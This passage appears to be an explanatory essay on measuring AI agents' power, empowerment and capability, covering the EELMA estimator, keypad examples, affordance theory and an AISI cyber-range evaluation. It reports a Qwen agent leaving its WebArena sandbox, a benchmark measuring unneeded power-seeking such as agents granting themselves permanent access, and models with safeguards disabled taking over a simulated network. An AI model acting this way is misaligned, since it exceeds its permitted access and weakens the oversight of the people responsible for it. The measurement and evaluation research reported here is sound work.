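where e ≈ 2.718 and β measures how strongly the agent favours actions that promise more reward. The proof assumes that every way of dividing a fixed total of reward among the states is equally likely, that every state is reachable, and that the probability of a course of action rises exponentially with the reward the agent expects from it.

The argument depends on goals that vary. If the agent can always get from anywhere to anywhere, one early action has almost no lasting effect on the distant future. It can still tell an observer something about that future by revealing what the agent wants, and so where it will spend its time. An agent with a single known goal has nothing to reveal. (The keypad falls outside the proof, because its one attempt has a permanent effect.)

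The bound also holds in only one direction. High effective empowerment guarantees some reward under these assumptions, but an agent can earn a lot of reward with very little effective empowerment.

### The EELMA estimator

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, applied the measure to language models that act in text environments such as games and websites. Counting how often each action leads to each state doesn't work well there, because the same situation can appear in countless different wordings. Their method, EELMA, has four steps:

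1. Collect text records of many runs. From each run, draw a state, the action the agent took there, and a later state.
2. Convert each text into a list of numbers with a pretrained language model, and compress the list to 32 numbers with a small network. Different descriptions of one situation can then end up close together.
3. Train two scores. One rates how well a later state fits the current state, and the other how well it fits the current state and the action together. Each score has to pick out the later state that really followed from a batch of later states taken from other runs.
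4. Subtract the state-only score from the state-and-action score, and average the difference over the records.

After training, each score approximates the logarithm of a probability, adjusted for how common the later state is overall. Subtracting the scores cancels this adjustment and leaves the log ratio in the definition. The result is an approximation, so some estimates are negative, although true mutual information never is.

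Song and colleagues checked EELMA in two games small enough to compute effective empowerment directly by counting. In one, GPT-4o-mini moved around a five-by-five grid with boxes on it. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the Tower of Hanoi, which involves moving disks between three rods without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. EELMA's estimates correlated strongly with the directly computed values across states, with typical errors of about 0.06 bits in the gridworld and 0.16 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

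Varied wording can throw the estimates off. When another model reworded every observation, the average estimate in the gridworld was 0.155 bits, close to the true 0.134. In the Tower of Hanoi it fell to 0.025 bits, against a true value of 0.295. (The main text reports small errors for reworded observations in both games, which is hard to square with that drop.)

### Changing the environment and changing the agent

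Song and colleagues first made the games harder without changing the agent. They raised the number of boxes on a four-by-four grid from four to seven, and the number of disks from three to five. As the games got harder, effective empowerment fell further below channel capacity, and average reward also fell.

Even a perfect agent would leave some capacity unused, so the distance from capacity is not simply a measure of incompetence. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that an agent pursuing one of N goals needs at most log₂ N bits, however large the channel's capacity. In their four-room example, a person who always reached the right room used only 2 of the 3.70 bits. The growing gap in the games looks like a failure of skill mainly because the agents also earned less.

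The other experiments come close to swapping the agent directly. Song and colleagues kept the grid at six boxes and the tower at four disks, and changed the agent in three ways.

- **Reasoning.** Agents normally had instructions to reason step by step before acting. Without those instructions, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.
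- **Memory.** Letting the agent see its last three responses instead of none raised the score in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits.
- **Model.** Closed models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generally scored higher than the open ones. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 scored higher than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference for Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2.

Channel capacity would have been the same across these variations, because the rules and available moves did not change. Effective empowerment did change, and it correlated strongly with average reward. It therefore depends at least partly on the agent, as a measure of capability should.

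The models date from 2023 to early 2025 and are several generations behind those of late 2026, so the scores are out of date. The comparisons still show what the measure responds to, but not whether it would distinguish between today's much stronger agents, which might all play these games almost perfectly.

### Websites and customer service

WebArena is a set of sandboxed websites on which agents carry out realistic tasks, such as finding the price range of a printer. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on it. In three of the four domains, effective empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with discounted reward, which counts a success for less the longer it takes. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. The Shopping domain showed no clear relationship. Song and colleagues suggest that the difficulty there was reasoning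 about prices, not navigating the site.

The agreement is weaker if we look at how many tasks each model solved. The table gives success rates and effective empowerment in bits for the three OpenAI models.

| Domain | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 11%, 0.42 | 14%, 0.51 | 12%, 0.38 |
| Reddit | 5%, 0.42 | 14%, 0.71 | 17%, 0.39 |
| Shopping admin | 9%, 0.36 | 15%, 0.46 | 17%, 0.36 |
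| Shopping | 16%, 0.50 | 13%, 0.69 | 15%, 0.55 |

GPT-4o has the highest effective empowerment in every domain, but it solved the most tasks only in GitLab. On Reddit, o3 solved more tasks than GPT-4o, although its effective empowerment was little more than half as high. o3 took about 20 steps per success, compared with 14 for GPT-4o, which is why GPT-4o has the higher discounted reward.

The environment also clearly affects the scores. GPT-4o solved about the same share of tasks on Reddit as in Shopping admin, but its effective empowerment was 0.71 bits in the first and 0.46 in the second. This may partly explain why the correlation with reward drops to 0.39 when all 16 combinations of model and domain are pooled. The simpler measures Song and colleagues tried, such as the variety of states visited, correlated with reward at 0.16 at most.

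Qwen's effective empowerment score on Reddit was about as high as those of GPT-4o-mini and o3, although it performed poorly. In 40% of its Reddit runs it left the sandbox, most often for the real Reddit. The agent was exerting influence, but none of it helped with the task. Counting that influence makes the score a worse guide to success, but it might help someone watching for unexpected behaviour.

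The results were more troubling on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark where agents call software tools to handle requests. Song and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen2.5. In the airline domain, effective empowerment rose with size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and ranked the models in the same order as discounted reward. In the retail domain, where every model failed at least 93% of tasks, effective empowerment fell with size. The smaller models made many different invalid tool calls, which produced different error messages. Their actions therefore carried a lot of information about what came next, but only because they failed in different ways. Across both domains the correlation with reward was 0.71, but that figure rests on six points and combines a domain where the measure tracked reward with one where it did not.

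### Predictable behaviour

A skilled agent can also score too low. The agent that knows the keypad code and always wants the door open is perfectly predictable, so its effective empowerment is zero. The table compares four agents when they always want the door open and when they want it jammed on half their visits.

| Agent | Always wants the door open | Wants it open half the time, jammed half the time |
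|---|---|---|
| Knows the code | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Has two candidates left, picks at random | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |
| Has no idea | 0.011 bits | 0.011 bits |
| Is certain of a wrong code | 0 bits | 0.006 bits |

With a single goal, the ranking makes no sense as a measure of capability. The agent with two candidate codes scores highest because it is unsure which is right, and its random guess determines whether the door opens. If it learned the code, its score would fall from 1 bit to zero while its success rate doubled. The expert scores the same as the agent that is certain of a wrong code, since both are perfectly predictable.

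With two goals, more skilled agents score higher. Song and colleagues vary the goals similarly. They prompt the agent with a random target cell in the gridworld and a random arrangement of disks in the Tower of Hanoi, and they set many different tasks for each WebArena site. A competent agent then takes different actions in the same state on different runs, and those actions carry information about where it will end up.

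This works only if the state leaves out the goal. An observer who knows the goal can again predict what a reliable expert will do, and the score goes back to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi and on WebArena, the prompt repeats the goal at every step, so embedding the whole prompt as the state would remove the variation that the random goals introduced.

The score also depends on the mix of goals. An expert that wants the door open on 90% of visits scores 0.47 bits, less than half of what it scores with an even mix, though it is just as skilled. The score depends too on whether different goals call for different behaviour. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that if a hundred goals lead to only two observable behaviours, an observer can learn at most 1 bit about the goal.

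Varying the goals doesn't stop random behaviour from raising measured empowerment either. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues split the information in an agent's actions into a part that reveals the goal and a part that the goal doesn't explain. For the agent with two candidates, 0.5 of the 0.81 bits come from the coin toss. The invented tool calls in the retail domain look like an extreme case of the second part. Researchers who assign the goals themselves could estimate the two parts separately. But they would then have to track goals, and avoiding that was one of EELMA's main attractions.

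Even the goal-revealing part doesn't guarantee success, as the interface with swapped connections showed.

### Spotting important actions

Predictability also limits the measure's use for flagging moments when an agent gains a lot of control, as Song and colleagues propose. They removed the automatic login from WebArena's shop administration site, so agents had to find the username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in on 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini never did, and neither did GPT-4o without memory, although the latter had only 20 runs.

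On average, typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. The estimator was given no information that logging in mattered. Valid entries scored high because they led to pages that the agent didn't otherwise reach.

But it could do this only because the agent often got the login wrong. Of GPT-4o's 509 password entries, 244 were valid. Suppose a valid password always leads to the administration pages and an invalid one never does. A valid entry then scores log₂ (1/q), where q is the share of entries that are valid. At q = 0.5 that is 1 bit, and at q = 0.99 it is 0.014 bits. Varying the tasks wouldn't help, because they all need the same password. An agent that almost always got into restricted systems would therefore score close to zero at the moment it got in, at least if the estimator had learned only from that agent's own runs. Comparing its actions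 with those of weaker agents on the same page could raise the score again, but the score would then depend on which agents were chosen.

### Related measurements

Other recent studies use "empowerment" or "power" to mean different things. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) looks at Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to create new ones, and treats an element as empowering if it offers many successful new combinations. The study tests how far these values, as opposed to uncertainty, explain players' choices. This concerns what an agent prefers, and an agent could prefer empowering elements without being able to do much with them.

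In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) measured how often models seek power they don't need. They put seven frontier models in charge of a sandboxed Linux computer and gave them routine jobs, 2,800 in total. A model asked to secure remote logins, for example, would be flagged if it also gave itself permanent access. After correction for errors by the automated judges, each model's estimated rate of power-seeking was between 0 and about 5%. By design, the benchmark doesn't score whether the model completes the job, so it measures propensity rather than capability.

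Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, make practical use of the effect of predictability. They train a coding assistant to increase the human programmer's empowerment rather than its own. A language model estimates how likely each continuation of the code is, and its uncertainty marks the points where the programmer has a real decision to make. The assistant is trained to help the programmer reach those points. The low information in predictable actions is an advantage here, because the programmer loses little influence by letting the assistant write predictable code.

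## Do these measures capture affordances more than capability?

Ordinary POWER, empowerment defined as channel capacity, and attainable utility computed from exact optimal values all stay the same when a guesser replaces the agent who knows the keypad code. That result generalises into an argument:

1. Capability is what can differ between two agents with the same body, the same access and the same situation.
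2. The three measures never differ between two such agents.
3. Therefore, the three measures do not register capability.

The conclusion follows, because a score that stays the same while capability changes doesn't measure the change. But the claim that the measures capture affordances also requires the scores to follow what a situation makes possible for a given body. They largely do, since cutting the wires behind the keypad lowers POWER, empowerment and the attainable utility of having the door open. However, POWER and attainable utility also depend on a choice of goals and a discount rate, and empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. If the only goal is a jammed door, an agent stuck behind one has the highest POWER possible, even though that situation offers it no affordances.

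### Whether the body counts as capability

The first premise follows from defining capability as a matter of knowledge, learning and planning. People often use the word more broadly, and would call a strong person more capable of moving a piano than a weak one even if both know how to do it. In this broader sense, a measure that depends on an agent's sensors and actuators captures some capability, because these belong to the agent.

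In a 2014 paper on agents that change their environment, Salge and colleagues tested how an agent's body affects its empowerment. In one simulation, an agent that could climb restructured the world around it. At each step, they estimated how much empowerment agents with other bodies would have had in its place. The other agents usually had less, and their scores varied wildly, because the climbing agent took no account of their needs. Between about turns 500 and 600, it happened to create a world that also suited an agent that could fly. The score at a given position therefore depends heavily on the agent's body, not its skill.

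A tool works in the same way. Salge and colleagues begin their survey by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew, even with no bottle to open at the moment. Most people would say yes, and empowerment is meant to explain why. But suppose one owner is a waiter and the other has never seen a corkscrew. The corkscrew adds the same amount to each owner's empowerment, because some sequence of hand movements would open a bottle for either of them.

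The survey also distinguishes the empowerment of the current state from an average over all states, weighted by their probability. Skill can affect this average if the weights reflect where the agent spends its time. Suppose an agent has 3 bits of empowerment in a hall and 1 bit in a side passage. A good navigator who spends 90% of its time in the hall averages 2.8 bits, while a poor one who spends 10% there averages 1.2. Each place still has the same empowerment for both, so the second premise still holds for any particular situation, which is what a measure of power usually describes.

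Anyone who prefers the broader use of "capability" can keep the argument and conclude instead that the measures capture bodily abilities, but not knowledge, learning or planning.

### What the maximum leaves out

The second premise needs no experimental support, because all three formulas take a maximum over possible behaviours, and two agents with the same states and actions have the same possible behaviours.

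Several related measures depend partly on the agent, such as penalties computed from learned values and an agent's estimate of its own empowerment. So does the version of POWER limited to policies that depend on what the agent has observed, though it reflects the agent's information and not its skill at planning.

A more radical objection is that the boundary between agent and environment is a modelling choice. Replacing the 1,000 codes with a list of what each agent can do deliberately let ordinary POWER distinguish the informed agent from the guesser. "The same body and the same access" has no definite meaning until someone draws the boundary. But once it is drawn, the second premise holds for whatever remains inside it. Moving the boundary changes which skills the score leaves out.

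Moving the boundary inwards until the agent contains only a goal, with all of its routines outside, still doesn't fully capture capability. The traveller whose map swaps the names of two towns has two routines, "go to the town marked A" and "go to the town marked B". If these are her actions, ordinary POWER is 2/3, because it is calculated using the routine that leads to the better town. She picks the other one every time, so her bounded-agent POWER is 1/3. Even a list of things she can reliably do overstates her capability, since she must also choose correctly from the list.

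### A ceiling for strong agents

A score that is the same for every agent can still be accurate for some of them. Turner and colleagues call optimal policies a reasonable way to formalise "highly intelligent agents". As an agent improves, its results approach the optimal value, so POWER might describe a very strong agent well even though it describes a weak one badly.

POWER is useful as a ceiling. With the same actions, goals and discount rate, no agent's bounded-agent POWER exceeds ordinary POWER. If removing the keypad lowers ordinary POWER to 1/2, we know without testing that even the most capable agent can't score above 1/2. High ordinary POWER is much less informative because it shows only that some policy would do well. The ceiling is also an average over goals, so an agent with a low ceiling might still be able to fully achieve a particular harmful goal.

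How close a strong agent gets to the ceiling depends on the environment as well as the agent. With a three-digit keypad, an agent that can test 999 codes in a perfect simulation reaches the ceiling of 2/3. With a four-digit keypad, the same agent gets the right code, by testing or guessing, only one time in ten. Its bounded-agent POWER is then about 0.517, although the ceiling is still 2/3.

An agent that lacks information can fall short of the optimum however well it reasons, as when there is no clue to the code. Better agents therefore approach the optimum when computation is the limit, but when information is the limit, they do so only if they can obtain what they lack.

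The defence is even weaker for empowerment, because getting better at achieving goals doesn't bring an agent closer to channel capacity. An expert who always wants the door open, for example, has an effective empowerment of zero.

### Affordances as relations

Gibson defined affordances as what the environment offers the animal, and he thought of the two as complementary. A puddle's surface affords standing to a water strider but not to a dog. If affordances depend on both the animal and the environment, it is too simple to say that a measure of them describes the environment.

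The philosopher Anthony Chemero defines affordances as relations between the abilities of organisms and features of the environment. *Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) quotes this definition and expands it to three terms, so that an object affords an action to a particular actor in a particular context. *Agent-Exploitation Affordances* (2026) follows Chemero in a scheme for representing what agents can do with objects. In this scheme, a mug has a grasping affordance for an agent only if the agent's capabilities match the mug's dispositions.

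This could undermine the contrast between affordance and capability. If "abilities" include knowing the code, the keypad affords opening only to the agent who knows it, which makes an affordance very close to a capability. A measure that gives the same score to the agent who knows the code and the one who doesn't would then capture neither affordances nor capabilities.

The answer depends largely on what counts as an ability. *Agent-Exploitation Affordances* draws on earlier work in which an agent's capabilities come from its components. On that account, two agents with identical hands can grasp the same mugs and press the same keys, so the keypad has the same affordances for both. Designers use "affordance" more narrowly than psychologists do, for possible actions that a person can readily perceive. In that sense, entering the right code is not an affordance for the guesser.

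Learning to walk is a harder case, because it involves neither a new body part nor a fact someone could write on a slip of paper. Eleanor Gibson, who developed the ecological approach with her husband, emphasised that children discover new affordances as they gain motor skills. Suppose an infant's legs are strong enough for walking, but the infant hasn't yet learned how. If its actions are muscle contractions, some sequence of them would make it walk across the room, and POWER already includes the result. On a view that ties affordances to motor skills, the floor doesn't yet afford walking to this infant, so POWER includes more than the infant's affordances.

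These measures leave out the agent's skill. They capture affordances more than capability if an affordance doesn't depend on whether the agent can find or carry out the steps, but not if it requires skill or perception.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) comes close to the relational view by treating empowerment as a property of the interface between an embodied agent and its environment. The paper states that empowerment is not meant to score a particular controller, since any actual policy may achieve less than the capacity. It still calls empowerment a "system-level capability", meaning what the body could do with suitable control, which this discussion has called an affordance.

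*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* supports the same view. It shows that one side's empowerment equals the other's plasticity, so a single number describes both the agent's influence and the environment's response. The paper also proves an upper limit on the sum of an agent's own empowerment and plasticity over the same interval, so an agent can't have the maximum of both at once.

But empowerment can belong to the interface between agent and environment and still be the same for an expert and a novice, just as whether a key fits a lock doesn't depend on whether the person holding it knows which way to turn it. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes empowerment as measuring the "breadth and accessibility" of an agent's repertoire of affordances. Breadth is right, but accessibility is right only if it means that the body can perform the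 actions and the sensors can register their effects, because the guesser has a full bit of empowerment without any reliable way to use it.

Takahashi and Hayashi use a separate measure for what the agent has learned. They call it "epiplexity" and define it as the mutual information between the agent's internal state and some unknown fact about its environment. At a keypad with a randomly chosen code, that fact could be the code.

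| Agent | Epiplexity about the code | Empowerment | Chance of opening the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the code | 9.97 bits | 1 bit | 1 |
| Has two candidates left | 8.97 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Has no idea | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.001 |
| Knows the code, wires cut | 9.97 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

Epiplexity changes when we swap the agent and empowerment changes when someone cuts the wires, but neither measure is enough to predict whether the door will open. Takahashi and Hayashi note that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success at a goal. For example, an agent could store the code and never connect it with the door.

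Their main interest is in how much energy learning and control require, so they divide both quantities by the energy used, in joules. This can make the controller matter again, but a cleverer controller can score lower. By default, they recommend including the energy the controller uses for computation. Suppose pressing the keys takes 1 joule, a simple controller uses another joule, and a cleverer one uses 9. At the keypad, the hands with the simple controller get 0.5 bits per joule and those with the cleverer one get 0.1, even if only the cleverer controller can work out the code. They warn that such figures are comparable only when reports state the boundary, the time horizon, the sensor resolution and how they count energy use.

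### Agent, environment and goal

To compare POWER with these other quantities, we can start with a value that depends on an agent, an environment and a goal. We can fix or average over each of them, and we can also replace the agent with the best possible one.

| Quantity | Agent | Environment | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an agent's policy | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Attainable utility | Best possible | Fixed | Fixed |
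| POWER | Best possible for each goal | Fixed | Averaged |
| Bounded-agent POWER | Fixed | Fixed | Averaged |
| Universal intelligence | Fixed | Averaged | Comes with the environment |

Empowerment doesn't measure value, but it resembles POWER in taking the best possible behaviour in one environment.

The last row is a definition of machine intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. They score an agent π by

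Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers all computable environments μ, which here issue rewards as well as observations. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, with rewards scaled so that this total never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ, so simpler environments count for more. No general procedure can compute K, and its value depends on the programming language, so practical tests can only approximate the definition.

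POWER evaluates a given environment by assuming a perfect agent, while universal intelligence averages a given agent's performance over a vast range of environments. Although universal intelligence fixes the agent, it doesn't quite measure the agent's capability, as a small version of the average shows.

This example uses 1,000 equally weighted doors, each with a different correct code. The agent faces the door with the code 417. The table gives the agent's chance of opening that door and its average chance over all 1,000 doors, both with and without a slip of paper that shows the code.

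| Agent | This door, no slip | All doors, no slips | All doors, each with a slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always enters 417 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Always guesses | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Reads the slip if there is one, otherwise guesses | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |

The agent that always enters 417 can open the door in front of it, but on average it does no better than a guesser. The agent that reads is much more adaptable than the other two, so it should score higher on universal intelligence. But at this door, with no slip to read, it is no more capable than the guesser. To measure capability in a given situation, we have to fix both the agent and the environment, as bounded-agent POWER does.

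In the discussion of Turner's 2020 talk about the captive and the soldiers, Ben Pace asked how to tell which policies an agent could find. Turner suggested imagining an algorithm about as intelligent as a human on Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence metric, and giving it different reward functions. That fixes a general level of ability, but the agents in the first two rows of the table have the same average and very different prospects at this door. We would still need to know which human-level algorithm it was and what it had already learned about the soldiers.

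Both averages need weights. When another audience member raised this about goals, Turner replied that treating every state's reward alike is a neutral choice in a system with finitely many states. This choice avoids a prior over every possible world, such as the one Legg and Hutter need, but the result still changes when the modeller splits a state into several.

### The share of the available gain

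Because bounded-agent POWER has ordinary POWER as its ceiling, we can ask how much of the available gain an agent captures. In Turner and colleagues' environment with five end states, POWER at the start is 1/2 for random action, 3/4 for the partly informed agent and 5/6 for an optimal one. Measured from random action, the partly informed agent's share is

(3/4 − 1/2) / (5/6 − 1/2) = 3/4

This calculation is an illustration and does not come from Turner and colleagues' paper. The environment offers a gain of 1/3, and the agent captures three quarters of it. That share is not a stable trait of the agent, even though the calculation seems to separate the agent from its environment. The table shows the share recalculated for the same agent with the same knowledge.

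| Position and goals | Random action | Partly informed agent | Optimal agent | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, independent uniform rewards | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5/6 | 3/4 |
| After going left, same rewards | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| After going right, same rewards | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Start, one random end state worth 1 and the rest 0 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1 | 1/2 |

One step takes the agent from capturing three quarters of the gain to capturing all of it or none. Changing the goals also matters. In the last row, the agent fails completely whenever the goal is one of the two end states it can't find. With uniform rewards, it can usually reach another end state that is nearly as good.

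The share also depends on the baseline. If we measure from zero instead of random action, the share at the start is (3/4) / (5/6) = 9/10. If we measure from an agent that can reach only the two left-hand end states deliberately, which scores 2/3, the share falls to 1/2. The share is negative when an agent scores below the baseline. The traveller with the faulty map scores 1/3, while random choice scores 1/2 and the best policy scores 2/3, so her share is −1.

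A score does not split into a part due to the environment and a part due to the agent that add up to the total, and the keypad shows why. The table gives bounded-agent POWER with independent uniform rewards.

| | Wires cut | Wires working |
|---|---|---|
| Agent guesses | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Agent knows the code | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Neither repairing the wires nor learning the code raises the score on its own, but doing both raises it by 1/6. The whole increase arrives with the second change, so it seems to come from capability if the wires are repaired first and from the environment if the agent learns the code first. We could credit each change with half the increase, but that would be an accounting rule rather than a discovery about the door.

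### A test that mixed access and ability

The same difficulty affects evaluations of deployed AI models. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it.

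The network, called Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate zones for corporate, management and research systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists protections including encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Unlike in its earlier tests, AISI planted no route in. The models started on a machine connected to the network but had no login details for the company's systems. The only objective AISI gave them was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

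*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of runs, and Zorz gives the typical time and cost.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI reported that the successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

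Several conditions made the task easier than it would be against a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network ran automated protection software, but no security team monitored it, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. One of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router also let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. This gave them an advantage AISI hadn't intended, because they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

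Comparing the three models on this network is close to swapping the agent, and the jump from no successes to success in every completed run is strong evidence of a difference in capability. But the success rates of the two newer models also depend on the access they had, so we can't tell from them how often either model would have succeeded if the router had been configured correctly or defenders had responded. AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model might also have improved the results.
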